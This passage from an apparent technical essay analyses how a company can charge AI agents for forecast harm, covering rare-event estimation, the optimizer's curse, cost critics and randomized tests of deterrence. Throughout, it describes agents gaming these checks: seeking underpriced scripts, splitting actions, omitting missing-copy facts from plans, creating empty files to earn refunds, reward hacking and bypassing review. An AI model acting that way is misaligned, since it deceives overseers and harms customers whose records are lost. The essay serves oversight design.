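The Brier score penalises this tenfold error as much as stating 50.09 per cent when the truth is 50. A gap of 0.01 between two forecasters' average Brier scores would be more than 12,000 times as large as that penalty. A forecaster that always stated zero would score, on average, only one millionth of a point worse than one that stated the true probability. There is also a 37 per cent chance that 1,000 migrations without a backup all go well, in which case both scores would rank the wrong forecaster first.

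Adding up the forecast probabilities and comparing the total with the number of losses is more revealing. Over 3,000 jobs, the wrong forecaster's probabilities add up to 0.3 expected losses. If they were right, two or more losses would occur less than 4 per cent of the time, but at the true rate this happens 80 per cent of the time. The check is expensive, though, because it requires 3,000 migrations without a backup, which at the true rate destroy records worth an average of 600,000 in total.

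### How many harmless jobs it takes

If each job has a probability p of causing a loss, the chance that n independent jobs are all harmless is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance falls below 5 per cent when n is about 3/p, so a company needs about that many jobs, all harmless, to conclude with 95 per cent confidence that the rate of loss is below p. If one job causes a loss, the company needs about 4.7/p jobs in total.

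| Claim about the loss rate | Harmless jobs needed | Jobs needed if one causes a loss |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,700 |
| Below 1 in 6,250, where the agent's choice changes | 19,000 | 30,000 |
| Below 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 474,000 |

The last row is the forecast for migrating with a backup. A company that does 1,000 migrations a year would need 300 years to support that forecast by counting outcomes.

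Estimating a rare failure rate precisely takes many runs. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* that measuring a rate of 1 in 100,000 with a standard error of a tenth of that rate takes about 10 million runs, enough for about 100 failures. Robots have the same problem even at higher failure rates. *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (2026) gives a failure rate of about 3.6 in 10,000 for one robot, so 100 failures would take about 280,000 runs.

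Overstated risks are easier to expose. If a forecaster puts the risk of harm from skipping the backup at 1 in 100, then 300 harmless jobs without the backup are enough to reject the forecast. But a high charge for skipping the backup prevents agents from running those jobs without it.

### When failures share a cause

These numbers hold only if the jobs are independent. Suppose instead that one release of the migration software in 100 is faulty, and that a faulty release loses records in 1 job out of 10 while the others lose none. The average risk is still 1 in 1,000, but 3,000 jobs on a single release have a 99 per cent chance of all being harmless, compared with 5 per cent if the jobs were independent.

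Those 3,000 jobs are excellent evidence that the current release is sound, but they say very little about the next one. Survey statisticians use a formula for the number of independent observations that a grouped sample is worth:

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here n is the number of jobs, m is the number in each group, and ρ is the correlation between jobs in the same group, about 0.1 in this example. A sample of 3,000 jobs on one release gives about as much information about the long-run average as 10 independent jobs. The company would need about 300 sound releases to reject the claim that 1 release in 100 is faulty.

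The shared cause leaves the average charge at 200 but concentrates the losses. A faulty release used for 3,000 jobs would cause about 300 losses, or 60 million in total, and a fund that collected 200 per job would have only 600,000 to pay for them. Forecasting the risk of each release separately is better. Running 44 migrations on harmless copies would reveal a faulty release 99 per cent of the time. The company could then charge 20,000 per job for using that release, or withdraw it.

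AI systems seem to fail in clusters. Kim and colleagues varied the names and numbers in school mathematics problems to make about 100,000 versions of each. In one problem, 82 per cent of the failures of the model gpt-oss-20b-low involved the fraction 2/7, so tests without that fraction would have missed most of them. Taking a majority vote over more answers made the clusters more distinct, because voting removes random mistakes and leaves consistent ones. An agent that checks its work by repeating it would also miss its consistent mistakes.

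*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) found that innocent rewordings of a request could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. A company that tests an agent on one set of instructions may therefore learn little about how it behaves when customers phrase the same request differently.

### Errors in the size of the loss

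A forecaster can also reach the right charge with the wrong probability and the wrong loss size, such as a 1 in 10,000 chance of losing 2 million. The company should check the two separately, because every job provides evidence about the probability, but only jobs that cause a loss provide evidence about the size. If 1 in 1,000 migrations without a backup causes a loss, it takes 50,000 of them to collect 50 losses.

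Even 50 losses may be too few to estimate the average. Suppose again that 99 per cent of losses cost 100,000 and the rest cost 10.1 million, for an average of 200,000. The largest 1 per cent then account for half of the total. There is a 60 per cent chance that none of them is among the 50, in which case the company estimates the average at 100,000 and sets every charge at half what it should be. If exactly one appears, the estimate is 300,000. An agent removing duplicates from a database would make the wrong choice if its charges were halved, because it chooses correctly only if a shared error multiplies them by at least 0.8.

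Some kinds of loss have no typical large size. In a Pareto distribution, a common model for such losses, the chance that a loss exceeds x is

(s/x)^α

where s is the smallest loss and α sets how quickly large losses become rare. The average is sα/(α − 1). If s is 33,333 and α is 1.2, the average is 200,000 and the largest 1 per cent of losses make up 46 per cent of the total. Lowering α to 1.1 raises the average to 367,000, and at 1 or below the average is infinite. No realistic number of losses would let the company tell 1.1 from 1.2 with much confidence. A known ceiling, such as the number of customers on file, makes the average finite and less sensitive to α.

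### More capable models and the upper tail

To score a forecast of size, a company can use the continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS. The forecaster gives a whole distribution, F(z), the probability that the outcome is at most z. If the outcome is y, the score is

CRPS = ∫ (F(z) − 1[z ≥ y])² dz

where 1[z ≥ y] is 1 if z is at least y and 0 otherwise. This adds up the Brier scores for every possible threshold, so a forecaster pays for putting too much probability on enormous outcomes.

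In May 2026, Merrill, Lee and Karger reported in *Is Capability a Liability?* that this score can reverse the ranking of AI forecasters. They tested up to 29 language models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to Claude Opus 4.6, and measured general ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. The models forecast quantities such as treasury and population in a simulated strategy game, giving a median and four other percentiles between the 10th and 90th.

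Merrill and colleagues then calculated the rank correlation between models' ability and accuracy, which is 1 if more capable models always do better and −1 if they always do worse. The correlation was 0.67 for the nearest forecasts in the game and −0.42 for the most distant. It was 0.45 on yes-or-no questions about the same games, with accuracy measured by the Brier score.

The reversal came from quantities that grow faster and faster until something stops them. More capable models detected the growth and projected it further, which put their 90th percentile far above the actual outcome. If a model puts that percentile at 1 million cases and only 1,000 occur, this part of the score penalizes it by about 100,000. If the percentile were 10,000, the penalty would be 900.

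| Series | Correlation between ability and accuracy |
|---|---|
| Simulated epidemics that an intervention ends | −0.62 |
| Steady growth with the same kind of drop | 0.61 |
| COVID-19 cases in 60 countries | −0.54 |
| House prices in 19 US cities from the end of 2005 | −0.67 |
| Prices in 12 episodes of hyperinflation | −0.59 |
| US measles, 1928–1962, 20 weeks ahead | −0.41 |
| Recent US influenza | 0.14, not significant |

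In a comparison of Llama models, both larger size and the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant appeared to make the problem worse. Telling the models what the numbers represented removed the reversal for COVID-19 but not for hyperinflation, even though models correctly identified the crisis in 46 of 48 answers when asked directly. For one Brazilian series, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote that a currency reform might stabilize prices, but its forecasts were about seven million times too high.

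Merrill and colleagues chose the COVID-19, housing and hyperinflation data because they knew the trends had broken, so those results do not show how often models fail in this way. The measles data is better evidence because it covers every usable season. There, the more capable models' higher estimates were closer to the truth in severe seasons, but hurt their accuracy more in the many ordinary ones. The tests also limited how much most models could reason, though the game results were slightly worse with reasoning on.

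The finding matters for harm that spreads, such as a fault that copies damaged records into more systems each day until an engineer notices. A capable model might project the growth too far and set a charge high enough to stop useful work. The study doesn't show that such models misjudge a 1 in 1,000 chance, because it included no forecasts beyond the 90th percentile. CRPS would not reveal that error. For a fixed loss of 200,000, it equals 200,000 times the Brier score. The forecaster who states 1 in 10,000 instead of 1 in 1,000 therefore scores only 0.16 worse per job, although the mistake costs society 168.

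### How people and markets treat small probabilities

People have trouble with small probabilities. According to *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, a post from the Forecasting Research Institute, they usually ignore very unlikely events but give them too much weight when asked about them. The form of the question also matters. Comments under *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* discuss a gap of about six orders of magnitude between answers from members of the public in percentages and in odds. The commenters expected a smaller gap among experts, but one noted that even three orders of magnitude would matter a great deal. A company should ask its panel in both forms and discuss any large difference before setting a charge.

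Subject expertise helps only sometimes. *Long range subjective probability* examines forecasts of rare events from 1988 and 1997, over periods of up to 25 years. Specialists did better than generalists at predicting the spread of nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to national borders.

In a 2022 tournament, 169 experts and superforecasters answered questions about threats to humanity, and 38 of the questions have since resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that experts in their own fields and superforecasters were about equally accurate. AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, though superforecasters had given this a 2.3 per cent chance and experts 8.6 per cent. An event with a 2.3 per cent chance should happen about once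 in 43 times, so one such surprise proves little. But both groups also underestimated AI on three other benchmarks. These four errors probably share a cause, so they are weaker evidence of a general bias against unlikely events than four unrelated errors would be.

Individual forecasters in the tournament did no better than a rule that assumed nothing would change, partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen. A harm model that always forecasts zero could look accurate for the same reason. Forecasters' accuracy on the resolved questions also had no clear relation to their estimates of long-run catastrophic risks. A panel's record on common events, such as failed first attempts at a migration, is therefore a useful test of competence but a poor guide to whose estimate of a rare disaster to trust.

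Markets tend to make the opposite mistake to the superforecasters'. Bürgi, Deng and Whelan (2026), in *Makers and Takers*, studied more than 300,000 contract prices on Kalshi. People who bought contracts for 10 cents or less lost over 60 per cent of their money on average, so the events happened less than half as often as the prices implied, even allowing for fees. Bettors call this the favourite–longshot bias. It appeared at every level of trading volume, though there were signs that it weakened in 2025. The contracts had at most ten days left, so the bias is largely separate from the interest-rate floor on long-dated prices. (Earlier research that Coelho cites found that market prices are too close to 50 per cent when settlement is far away.)

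Bürgi and colleagues reproduced the bias by assuming that traders disagree moderately and slightly overestimate small probabilities. A company could reduce such prices by the average bias, but a correction estimated from sport and politics might not suit software failures. A more basic problem is that Kalshi's quotes run from 1 to 99 cents, so no contract can show a probability below 1 per cent. Both charges for the migration would therefore be at least 2,000, which is high enough to stop the job.

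### Breaking the event into steps

A rare event is often a sequence of more common ones. Suppose records are lost when copying fails unnoticed (1 job in 50), the old server is erased before anyone checks (1 in 5 of those cases) and no other copy exists (1 in 4 of those):

1/50 × 1/5 × 1/4 = 1/1,000

Estimating each step to within 10 per cent takes about 5,600 observations in total, and the product of these estimates is accurate to about 17 per cent. Reaching the same accuracy by counting losses directly would take about 33,000 jobs. Engineers can also observe the later steps on test systems, where nobody loses anything.

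This approach could support the forecast for migrating with a backup. If the risk without a backup is 1 in 1,000, the company only has to show that restoring the records from a backup fails less than 1 time in 100. About 300 successful test restores are enough, whereas checking the forecast directly would take about 300,000 harmless migrations.

Each probability must be conditional on the earlier steps, because a fault that spoils the original copy may also spoil the backup. If a backup fails in half of the cases where it is needed, the true risk is 1 in 2,000 and the charge should be 100, even if test restores went well. Leaving out a route to the loss also makes the charge too low. But if three forecasters, one for each step, all double their estimates to be safe, the charge is eight times too high.

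Engineers use the same idea in subset simulation, which estimates a chain of more likely events that lead up to the rare one. *SCARCE* (2026) argues that the method is limited because experts must define these events, particularly for language models, where there is often no natural measure of how close a conversation is to a violation. It proposes learning the events from data instead. This saves experts some work, but the data must contain examples that come close to the failure.

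### Testing where failures are likely

Importance sampling tests risky cases more often and then corrects for having done so. Suppose almost all losses come from the 1 per cent of databases with an unusual file format, where 1 migration in 10 loses records. In 1,000 tests on randomly chosen databases, the company would expect one loss. If it gives half of the tests to the unusual format, it expects 50. Each of those losses counts as 0.01/0.5 = 0.02, because the tests contain 50 times as many unusual databases as real jobs do:

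50 × 0.02 / 1,000 = 1/1,000

These 1,000 tests are about as informative as 50,000 random ones. If the company forgot the correction, it would report a 5 per cent risk and charge 10,000.

Kim and colleagues used an algorithm to find which inputs to concentrate on. In the best case, it needed 156 times fewer runs than random testing for the same precision. But the algorithm learns from failures, so a round of tests that finds none doesn't improve its choice of inputs. The study left out combinations of model and problem where failures were too rare, which are the cases most like a well-run migration.

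Angell and colleagues instead steer the model toward unsafe answers, then weight each answer by the original model's probability of producing it divided by the steered model's. They could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples, and their results matched those of ordinary sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples. This method estimates how often a model produces a harmful answer, but a forecast charge also requires the probability and size of the damage that follows.

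The estimate can go wrong when the chosen tests almost never include a certain kind of failure, a problem that *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) calls under-coverage. If such a failure turns up, its weight is so large that one test can dominate the estimate, and if it doesn't, the estimate is too low. A common safeguard is to draw some tests from ordinary jobs, which limits the weights. If half the tests are drawn that way, no weight can exceed 2.

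### Extrapolating from the worst cases

Extreme-value methods use the most dangerous cases in a small test to predict the worst cases in a much larger one. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, start by estimating the probability p that each request to a model leads to a given bad behaviour. They convert it to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), and take the ten highest scores. For large scores, theory suggests a straight line:

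ln(share of requests scoring above ψ) = aψ + b

They fitted a and b to the ten points and extended the line to rarer requests. They used 900 requests to predict the highest probability among 90,000. For misuse, 86 per cent of these forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all settings in their main test, about a third of the forecasts were too low, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the requests.

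An error of a factor of ten is impressively small for this purpose but too large for setting many charges. An estimate ten times too low would lead the migrating agent to skip its backup, and one ten times too high would make the agent removing duplicates refuse its job. Since most of the errors were overestimates, a company that used the method to set charges would stop useful work more often than it would allow harm.

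Jones and colleagues tested the method on deployments up to 1,000 times larger than the test set. They assume the test and the deployment involve the same kinds of request, so the method doesn't account for a new tool or for users who adapt. They also note that relying on only ten points makes the result sensitive to which requests happened to be in the test.

### Near-misses

A near-miss is a job in which some of the steps toward a loss occurred but the loss did not, for example because an engineer found a second copy. Suppose 1,000 migrations produce 20 near-misses and no losses. Taking the near-misses into account hardly changes the upper limit on the risk. With no losses among 20 near-misses, up to 14 per cent of such incidents could end in a loss, at 95 per cent confidence. Multiplying this by the near-miss rate of 2 per cent gives an upper limit of 0.28 per cent per migration, compared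 with 0.3 per cent from counting the 1,000 migrations directly.

Near-misses can help estimate the risk of a loss if the company has separate evidence of how often they turn into losses. If engineers reproduce the failure 1,000 times on test systems and cannot recover the records in 50 of them, the conversion rate is 5 per cent. Multiplying that by the 2 per cent near-miss rate gives an estimated risk of 1 in 1,000. The calculation assumes that real losses begin in the same way as the near-misses that people notice.

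Better reporting can also raise the charge without any change in risk. If a new monitor doubles the number of recorded near-misses, the company must halve the conversion rate, or it will charge twice as much for the same action. Teams that expect a higher charge may stop reporting near-misses.

### Upper limits in place of best guesses

When a company has little evidence about a risk, it could charge for the highest risk it can't rule out. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) combines this kind of upper limit on risk with tests that focus on likely failures, so it takes fewer tests to lower the limit. The true risk is no higher than the limit, with a stated probability, if the weighted tests represent the real jobs.

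But an upper limit, like any charge for the worst plausible case, can penalize a safer method for being new. Suppose engineers have had 50 losses in 50,000 migrations without a backup, and none in 1,000 migrations with new backup software. The 95 per cent upper limits on the chance of a loss are 1 in 790 without a backup and about 1 in 330 with one. The charges are then about 253 and 600, so an agent ordered to migrate would skip the backup, although skipping it is 100 times as dangerous. An agent free to do nothing would refuse the job until the new software had completed about 8,600 migrations without a loss.

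A best guess can also overcharge a safe action. Laplace's rule of succession, which treats every loss rate as equally likely at the start, gives a risk of 1 in 1,002 after 1,000 harmless jobs. At that risk, the charge for making a backup would be about 200, the same as the correct charge for skipping it. The much lower charge of 2 depends on knowing how backups work and testing that they restore the records. A company can base its charges on that knowledge and reserve upper limits on the risk for deciding which actions to block, where the possible loss is large enough to justify turning down some safe jobs.

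## When the agent seeks out actions whose harm is underestimated

An agent that chooses partly by comparing charges tends to pick actions whose harm forecasters have underestimated. A company can therefore charge too little for the actions its agent takes, even after testing its forecasts on thousands of ordinary jobs.

### Twenty ways to skip a backup

When the charge for skipping the backup was noisy (σ = 1), it fell below 32 in about 3 per cent of jobs, and the agent skipped the backup in those. That agent had only one way to skip it. Suppose it can now choose among 20 migration scripts that all skip the backup. Each earns 100 and has a true expected harm of 200, but each has its own forecast with its own random error. The agent needs only one charge below 32. If q is the chance of this for one script and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one of n scripts slips through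 is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

| Scripts that skip the backup | Chance that at least one costs less than 32 | Average value of the job to everyone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 per cent | 62 |
| 5 | 16 per cent | 42 |
| 20 | 49 per cent | −15 |
| 100 | 97 per cent | −94 |

With 16 or more scripts, the company would do better to cancel the job, even though the forecaster is as good as before.

These forecasts have a mean of about 330, so they are not too low on average. If the company scaled them down to a mean of exactly 200, the figure for 20 scripts would rise from 49 to 85 per cent.

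The calculation assumes that errors about different scripts are independent. A forecaster will probably make similar errors about similar scripts, so the agent gains less by searching. With a correlation of 0.5 between the logarithms of the errors, the chance for 20 scripts falls to 26 per cent. At 0.9 it is 10 per cent, and at 1 it returns to 3 per cent. But when the shared part of the error is a large underestimate, nearly all the scripts are undercharged at once, and comparing their charges won't reveal the mistake.

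A harm model also gives the same script the same forecast every time, so an agent that finds a script whose harm it underestimates can use that script on every similar job. If agents reuse such scripts whenever they find them, there is a 49 per cent chance that the company's agents skip all their backups, and hundreds of jobs may pass before anyone loses records.

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) named this effect. In its simplest example, which *Optimizer's curse* reproduces, three options are each worth exactly zero, and each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. Every estimate is right on average, but the highest of the three is 0.85 on average, so anyone who picks it should expect to be disappointed by that much. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) notes that the disappointment is smaller when the options' true values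 are further apart. Likewise, in the migration, if skipping the backup had an expected harm of 2,000 instead of 200, the chance that one of the 20 scripts slipped through would be below 0.1 per cent.

### Accurate models that fail on the chosen action

A more accurate model does not necessarily solve the problem. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, construct a model that fits past data almost perfectly but fails completely on the action it recommends.

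In their example, the benefit of a treatment rises steadily with the dose and then drops to zero just before the maximum. The model is a straight line fitted to past data that cover all doses equally. Suppose the benefit peaks at 100, at 99 per cent of the maximum dose. The line's predictions then differ from the true benefits by only about 1.2 on average. But the line keeps rising, so the dose chosen using it is the maximum, where the predicted benefit is 99.5 and the true benefit is zero. More data would not help, because the example already assumes an unlimited amount.

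This model, which Bastani and colleagues describe as well calibrated, is calibrated only on average. In the top 1 per cent of doses, the line predicts a benefit of about 99, but the true benefit averages 50. A separate check of the doses with the highest predicted benefit would have caught the error. For the same reason, a company should separately check its forecasts for the actions that seem to offer the most benefit for their price.

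The second construction uses a model that could, in principle, match the truth exactly. The error comes from regularisation, a standard technique that keeps a model from fitting scarce data too closely. In a version for harm forecasts, larger databases might be riskier and two software tools equally safe, but with almost all past jobs using the first tool. The records can't show whether the risk comes from size alone or from size combined with the first tool, so regularisation splits the risk equally between the two explanations. The forecasts are then correct for the first tool but half what they should be for the second.

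In the deduplication job, an agent that switches to the second tool is therefore charged 75 for running the script over everything and 50 for working in stages, instead of the correct 150 and 100. The agent runs the script, which is the wrong choice. Another model trained on separate records would not expose the error, because it would split the risk in the same way.

Bastani and colleagues also simulated a programme that assigns refugees to 43 locations to raise employment. They designed the data so that no assignment could improve expected employment. A standard method, which uses one model to both choose and evaluate the assignments, still estimated gains of around 60 per cent. Earlier papers that used similar methods had reported gains of 22 to 75 per cent for real refugees. Evaluating the assignments with models trained on resampled data removed most of the bias for one type of model,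 only some of it for a second and none for a third.

The simulation shows that the evaluation method is unreliable, but not that the real programme fails. *Robustness of Refugee-Matching Gains to Off-Policy Evaluation Choices* (Bansak, Paulson and colleagues, 2026) re-estimated the programme's gains with methods that give extra weight to refugees whose actual location happened to match the proposed one. The gains were consistent in size and statistically significant in most cases.

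In an earlier proposal, *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization*, Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2025) account for the winner's curse by looking for policies that have a high predicted benefit and are also likely to pass a statistical test on new data. They used a trial that sent 680,000 pharmacy patients one of 22 text messages about flu vaccination, or none. Choosing the message with the best forecast for each patient was predicted to raise vaccinations by 20 per cent, but on held-out data the increase was 3.5 per cent and not statistically significant. Their method achieved about the same increase with statistical significance, partly by choosing at random among several messages for about half the patients, which kept its choices closer to those in the original trial.

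A company can apply the same principle by keeping its agent to actions similar to those whose outcomes forecasters have seen. The statistical test itself would be hard to use for losses as rare as 1 in 1,000.

### Training against a learned cost model

Reinforcement learning carries out a similar search over many rounds of training, even if the agent never lists 20 scripts and compares them. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) cites work from 2023 that found that the gap between a learned reward and the true one grows predictably with the strength of optimisation.

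Cost critics, the models that estimate the total cost still to come, have their own version of the problem. Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*, trace it to the inequality

E[min(Q + error)] ≤ min Q

where Q is the true cost of each possible next action and the minimum is over those actions. Suppose there are two next actions, both with an expected cost of 200, and each estimate is equally likely to be 100 too high or 100 too low. The lower estimate is 100 three times out of four and 300 otherwise, so it averages 150. A critic that assumes the agent will take the cheaper-looking action learns a cost of 150 for the step before, and the underestimate spreads to earlier steps.

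Gao and colleagues compared critics' cost estimates with average costs over 1,000 simulated runs and found that two standard training methods consistently produced underestimates. To correct this, they store unsafe situations in a memory and raise the estimated cost of anything similar. This brought the estimates close to the true costs and reduced violations of the cost limit. Adding a fixed amount to every estimate worked less well, and adding 5 led to more violations than adding 3. But their simulated agents encountered unsafe situations often enough to fill the memory. A company that has never lost any records would have to fill it with simulated losses or near-misses.

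Training can also make one kind of failure more common while raising an agent's overall success rate, as *CriticHack* (2026) found in robots trained on learned visual rewards. A company that tracked only how many migrations its agents completed could miss a similar rise in skipped backups.

Agents can also learn to exploit wording. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) cites a case in which a prompt change raised a system's score for reasoning quality from 23.1 to 80.0 per cent. The new prompt led the system to imitate the expected wording, but it became no more precise at finding defects. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies. A harm model might similarly learn to rate plans containing the word "backup" as safe, and the agent would then learn to include the word.

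A charge that is too low can do damage during training even if the safe action still scores highest. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) shows that an agent can stall near a bad action that scores above the agent's current average but below the best action. If skipping the backup had a charge of 50, for example, it would score 50 and making the backup would score 68. An agent with an average score of 10 might first learn to skip the backup and then take a long time to learn to make it. If developers stopped training before then, they would release an agent that skips backups.

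### Splitting, delegation and missing information

Training can also change what the agent gives forecasters to assess. If some way of working lowers the agent's charges, training makes it more common, whether or not the agent intends any deception.

The agent might split a harmful action into parts that each carry a small charge. If the company waives charges below 5, an agent that moves 10,000 customers' records in 100 batches, each with a charge of 2, would pay nothing. The parts of an action can also look harmless when forecasters consider them separately. Deleting one of two copies of the records does no harm while the other copy exists, so a forecaster who doesn't know about the first deletion will also set a charge of zero for the second.

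The company can prevent this by charging for the change in forecast harm at each step, as it would with a cost critic. If V₀ is the forecast at the start of the job and Vₙ is the forecast after step n, the charges add up to

(V₁ − V₀) + (V₂ − V₁) + … + (Vₙ − Vₙ₋₁) = Vₙ − V₀

Splitting an action into parts doesn't change the total charge, provided the forecaster has the full history and the company waives nothing. Refunds can be exploited, though. In the staged migration, an agent that went back to make a backup recovered most of its charge. If the forecaster counts an empty file with the right name as a backup, the agent will learn to create empty files. The company should therefore pay a refund only after an independent check, such as restoring a few records.

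An agent might also pass the work to another agent. Asking a second agent to move the records by noon only involves sending a message, and a forecaster who considers just the message will predict no harm. If both agents belong to the company, it can charge all the work to one account. If the second belongs to a supplier, the company has to charge for the request itself, based on what the supplier's agent will probably do. Charging both agents in full would count the harm twice and discourage delegation even when the second agent is safer.

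The agent often writes the description that forecasters read, so it can also leave things out. Suppose again that 9 in 10 databases have a second copy, so skipping the backup is harmless. For the rest, skipping it has an expected harm of 2,000. If a plan doesn't mention a copy, forecasters charge the average, 200. Agents that find a copy will report it and be charged nothing. Agents that find none won't mention it and will be charged 200, a tenth of the correct amount. On an urgent job, where skipping the backup is worth an extra 500, the agents without a copy will skip it.

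The company should instead charge 2,000 whenever a plan doesn't mention a copy, which also gives the agent a reason to look for one. This works only if someone can verify the agent's report. It also can't help with a danger that the agent has noticed but nobody else has thought to ask about.

### Making low forecasts harder to exploit

The table shows how several changes affect the chance that at least one of the unsafe scripts costs less than 32. Errors are independent between scripts, and the charge for making a backup stays at 2.

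| Change | Chance that an unsafe script slips through |
|---|---|
| None, with 20 scripts | 49 per cent |
| The agent may compare only 5 scripts | 16 per cent |
| Average of four models that share half of their error variance | 19 per cent |
| Average of four models with independent errors | 0.2 per cent |
| Charge at the 95 per cent upper limit | 0.5 per cent |

The averages are of the logarithms of the charges. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025), a review, includes using several models among its remedies. But the third and fourth rows show that this is much less effective when the models make the same mistakes. Models trained on resampled versions of the same records will probably share many errors, as the refugee simulation showed. A harm model and a panel that inspects the script directly would probably share fewer.

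Upper limits do well in the table because the company knows exactly how noisy the forecasts are. They also make every charge for skipping the backup about five times higher, which would make the agent removing duplicates refuse its job. A more basic problem is that an upper limit covers only the errors its method accounts for.

In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025) train a language model to keep its average harm score, plus a margin for uncertainty, below a limit. They then test it on new prompts and release it only if an upper confidence bound on its average harm score is below the limit. In 30 trials, the method never produced a language model that broke the limit. But the same learned scoring model was used in training and in the test, so an agent that had learned to exploit the scoring model's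 errors would pass the test too. The guarantee also assumes that users' prompts don't change after training.

Smith and Winkler propose a Bayesian remedy that moves each estimate toward the typical value for options of its kind. Suppose the true charges for scripts that skip the backup vary around 200 as widely as forecasts vary around the truth (σ = 1 for both). A script with a forecast charge of 20 then has an expected harm of about 81, so the agent makes the backup. It would skip the backup only if the original forecast were below about 3, which would bring the adjusted charge under 32. This adjustment prevents less useful work than an upper limit does because it also lowers unusually high forecasts. However, the company has to know the typical value, which it won't for a kind of action its agent has just invented.

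Forecasters can also learn from what the current agent does. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026), people label a small sample of the agent's latest runs during training, and developers use the labels to update the cost model. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* reports that repeated retraining makes the gap between learned and true rewards grow more slowly, but that each round helps less. Even if a sample of recent jobs contains no losses, reviewers can check whether the backups are real, and they should start with the jobs that had unusually low charges.

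Developers can also limit how far training moves the agent from its original behaviour. They often use a KL penalty, which lowers the agent's score as its choices diverge from those of a reference agent. As *CriticHack* explains, the best policy under this penalty multiplies the reference agent's probability of each action by e^(score/β), where β is the strength of the penalty, and then rescales the results to sum to 1.

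Suppose the reference agent uses an underpriced script in 1 per cent of jobs and makes a backup in the rest. The script is charged 20 and scores 80, while making a backup scores 68. With a weak penalty (β = 2), training raises the script's share to 80 per cent of jobs. With β = 12, its share rises only to about 3 per cent. Correct charges still work under this stronger penalty. A script correctly charged 200 scores 168 less than making a backup, so training cuts its probability relative to the backup's by a factor of more than a million.

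A KL penalty can distinguish the two cases because underestimating an unsafe script's harm can give it only a small lead in score. Even with no charge for harm, the script scores 100, which is 32 more than making the backup. But the harm itself has no such limit. If the migration put one billion at risk, a script that the reference agent used in 1 per cent of jobs would cause an expected harm of 10,000 per job even before training. A KL penalty keeps the agent close to its original behaviour, so it helps only if that behaviour is already safe enough.

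## Testing whether the charge deters harm

Accurate forecasts do little good if the agent behaves as it would have without the charge. This could happen if the charge comes out of a budget that doesn't affect the agent's score. The company therefore has to test the agent's behaviour as well as the forecasts, and it can start with tests that put nobody at risk.

### Before the charge takes effect

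The company can first calculate charges for real jobs without applying them. After 1,000 migrations, it can compare the charges with the gains and work out how often a charge would have changed the agent's choice or made it refuse the job. If the charges would have stopped 300 jobs, engineers can find out why before any work is lost. The company can also use this stage to find actions that have no forecast and to record how the agent behaves without charges.

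Next, the company can replay past cases. It gives forecasters only the records that existed before each action and calculates the charge their forecasts would have produced. The cases should include ordinary jobs as well as disasters, because if they were all disasters, a forecaster that gave every action a 50 per cent chance of harm would look good.

### Charging a random half of the tasks

The company then applies charges to a random half of a set of comparable tasks, preferably on harmless copies. *MemeEconomy* (2026), a simulated contest in which AI agents choose content to post, shows why random selection matters. Agents picked harmful content 63.3 per cent of the time after a removal and 34.5 per cent after a clean round, and the paper concludes that removal does not deter. But agents that usually pick harmful content also tend to have more posts removed, so the gap may partly reflect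 which agents had posts removed.

If the agent sees each charge before acting, the company can randomly choose which tasks carry charges. If the agent instead learns from charges during training, it may carry its habits over to uncharged tasks, so the company should train separate copies with and without charges.

Two rates show how the agent responds:

Harmful choice rate = harmful actions taken / tasks with a good harmless alternative

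Drop rate = useful harmless tasks refused / useful harmless tasks offered

*Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* (2026) uses a similar design, in which the model can always take a harmless action instead. It also separates attempts from completed actions, because models sometimes try the harmful action and then change course. A company should count attempts too, since a failed attempt shows that the charge did not deter the agent.

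Harmful choices are common enough to measure, unlike the losses they may lead to. With about 390 independent tasks in each half, the test has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall in the harmful choice rate from 50 to 40 per cent.

A penalty can change both rates at once. *The Helpful Agent Problem* (Choudhury, Sarker and Zilberstein, 2026) studied coding agents that could help one another by changing shared files without the required review. Every task in the penalty experiment had a harmless way to help. The researchers counted help as harmful if it made an absent team's tests fail and undoing it made them pass again.

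| | No penalty | Penalty for harmful help |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks in which an agent helped | 77.5 per cent | 70.5 per cent |
| Share of that help that was harmful | 43.9 per cent | 24.1 per cent |
| Tasks with harmful help | 34 per cent | 17 per cent |
| Tasks with harmless help | 43 per cent | 54 per cent |

The last two rows come from multiplying the first two. Harmless help became more common, so the agents did not simply stop helping. But they helped less overall, and the agents that needed help completed fewer tasks. Because all this help bypassed review, the company might not count the whole reduction as a loss. The experiment penalized observed harm, so it does not show how agents respond to a forecast.

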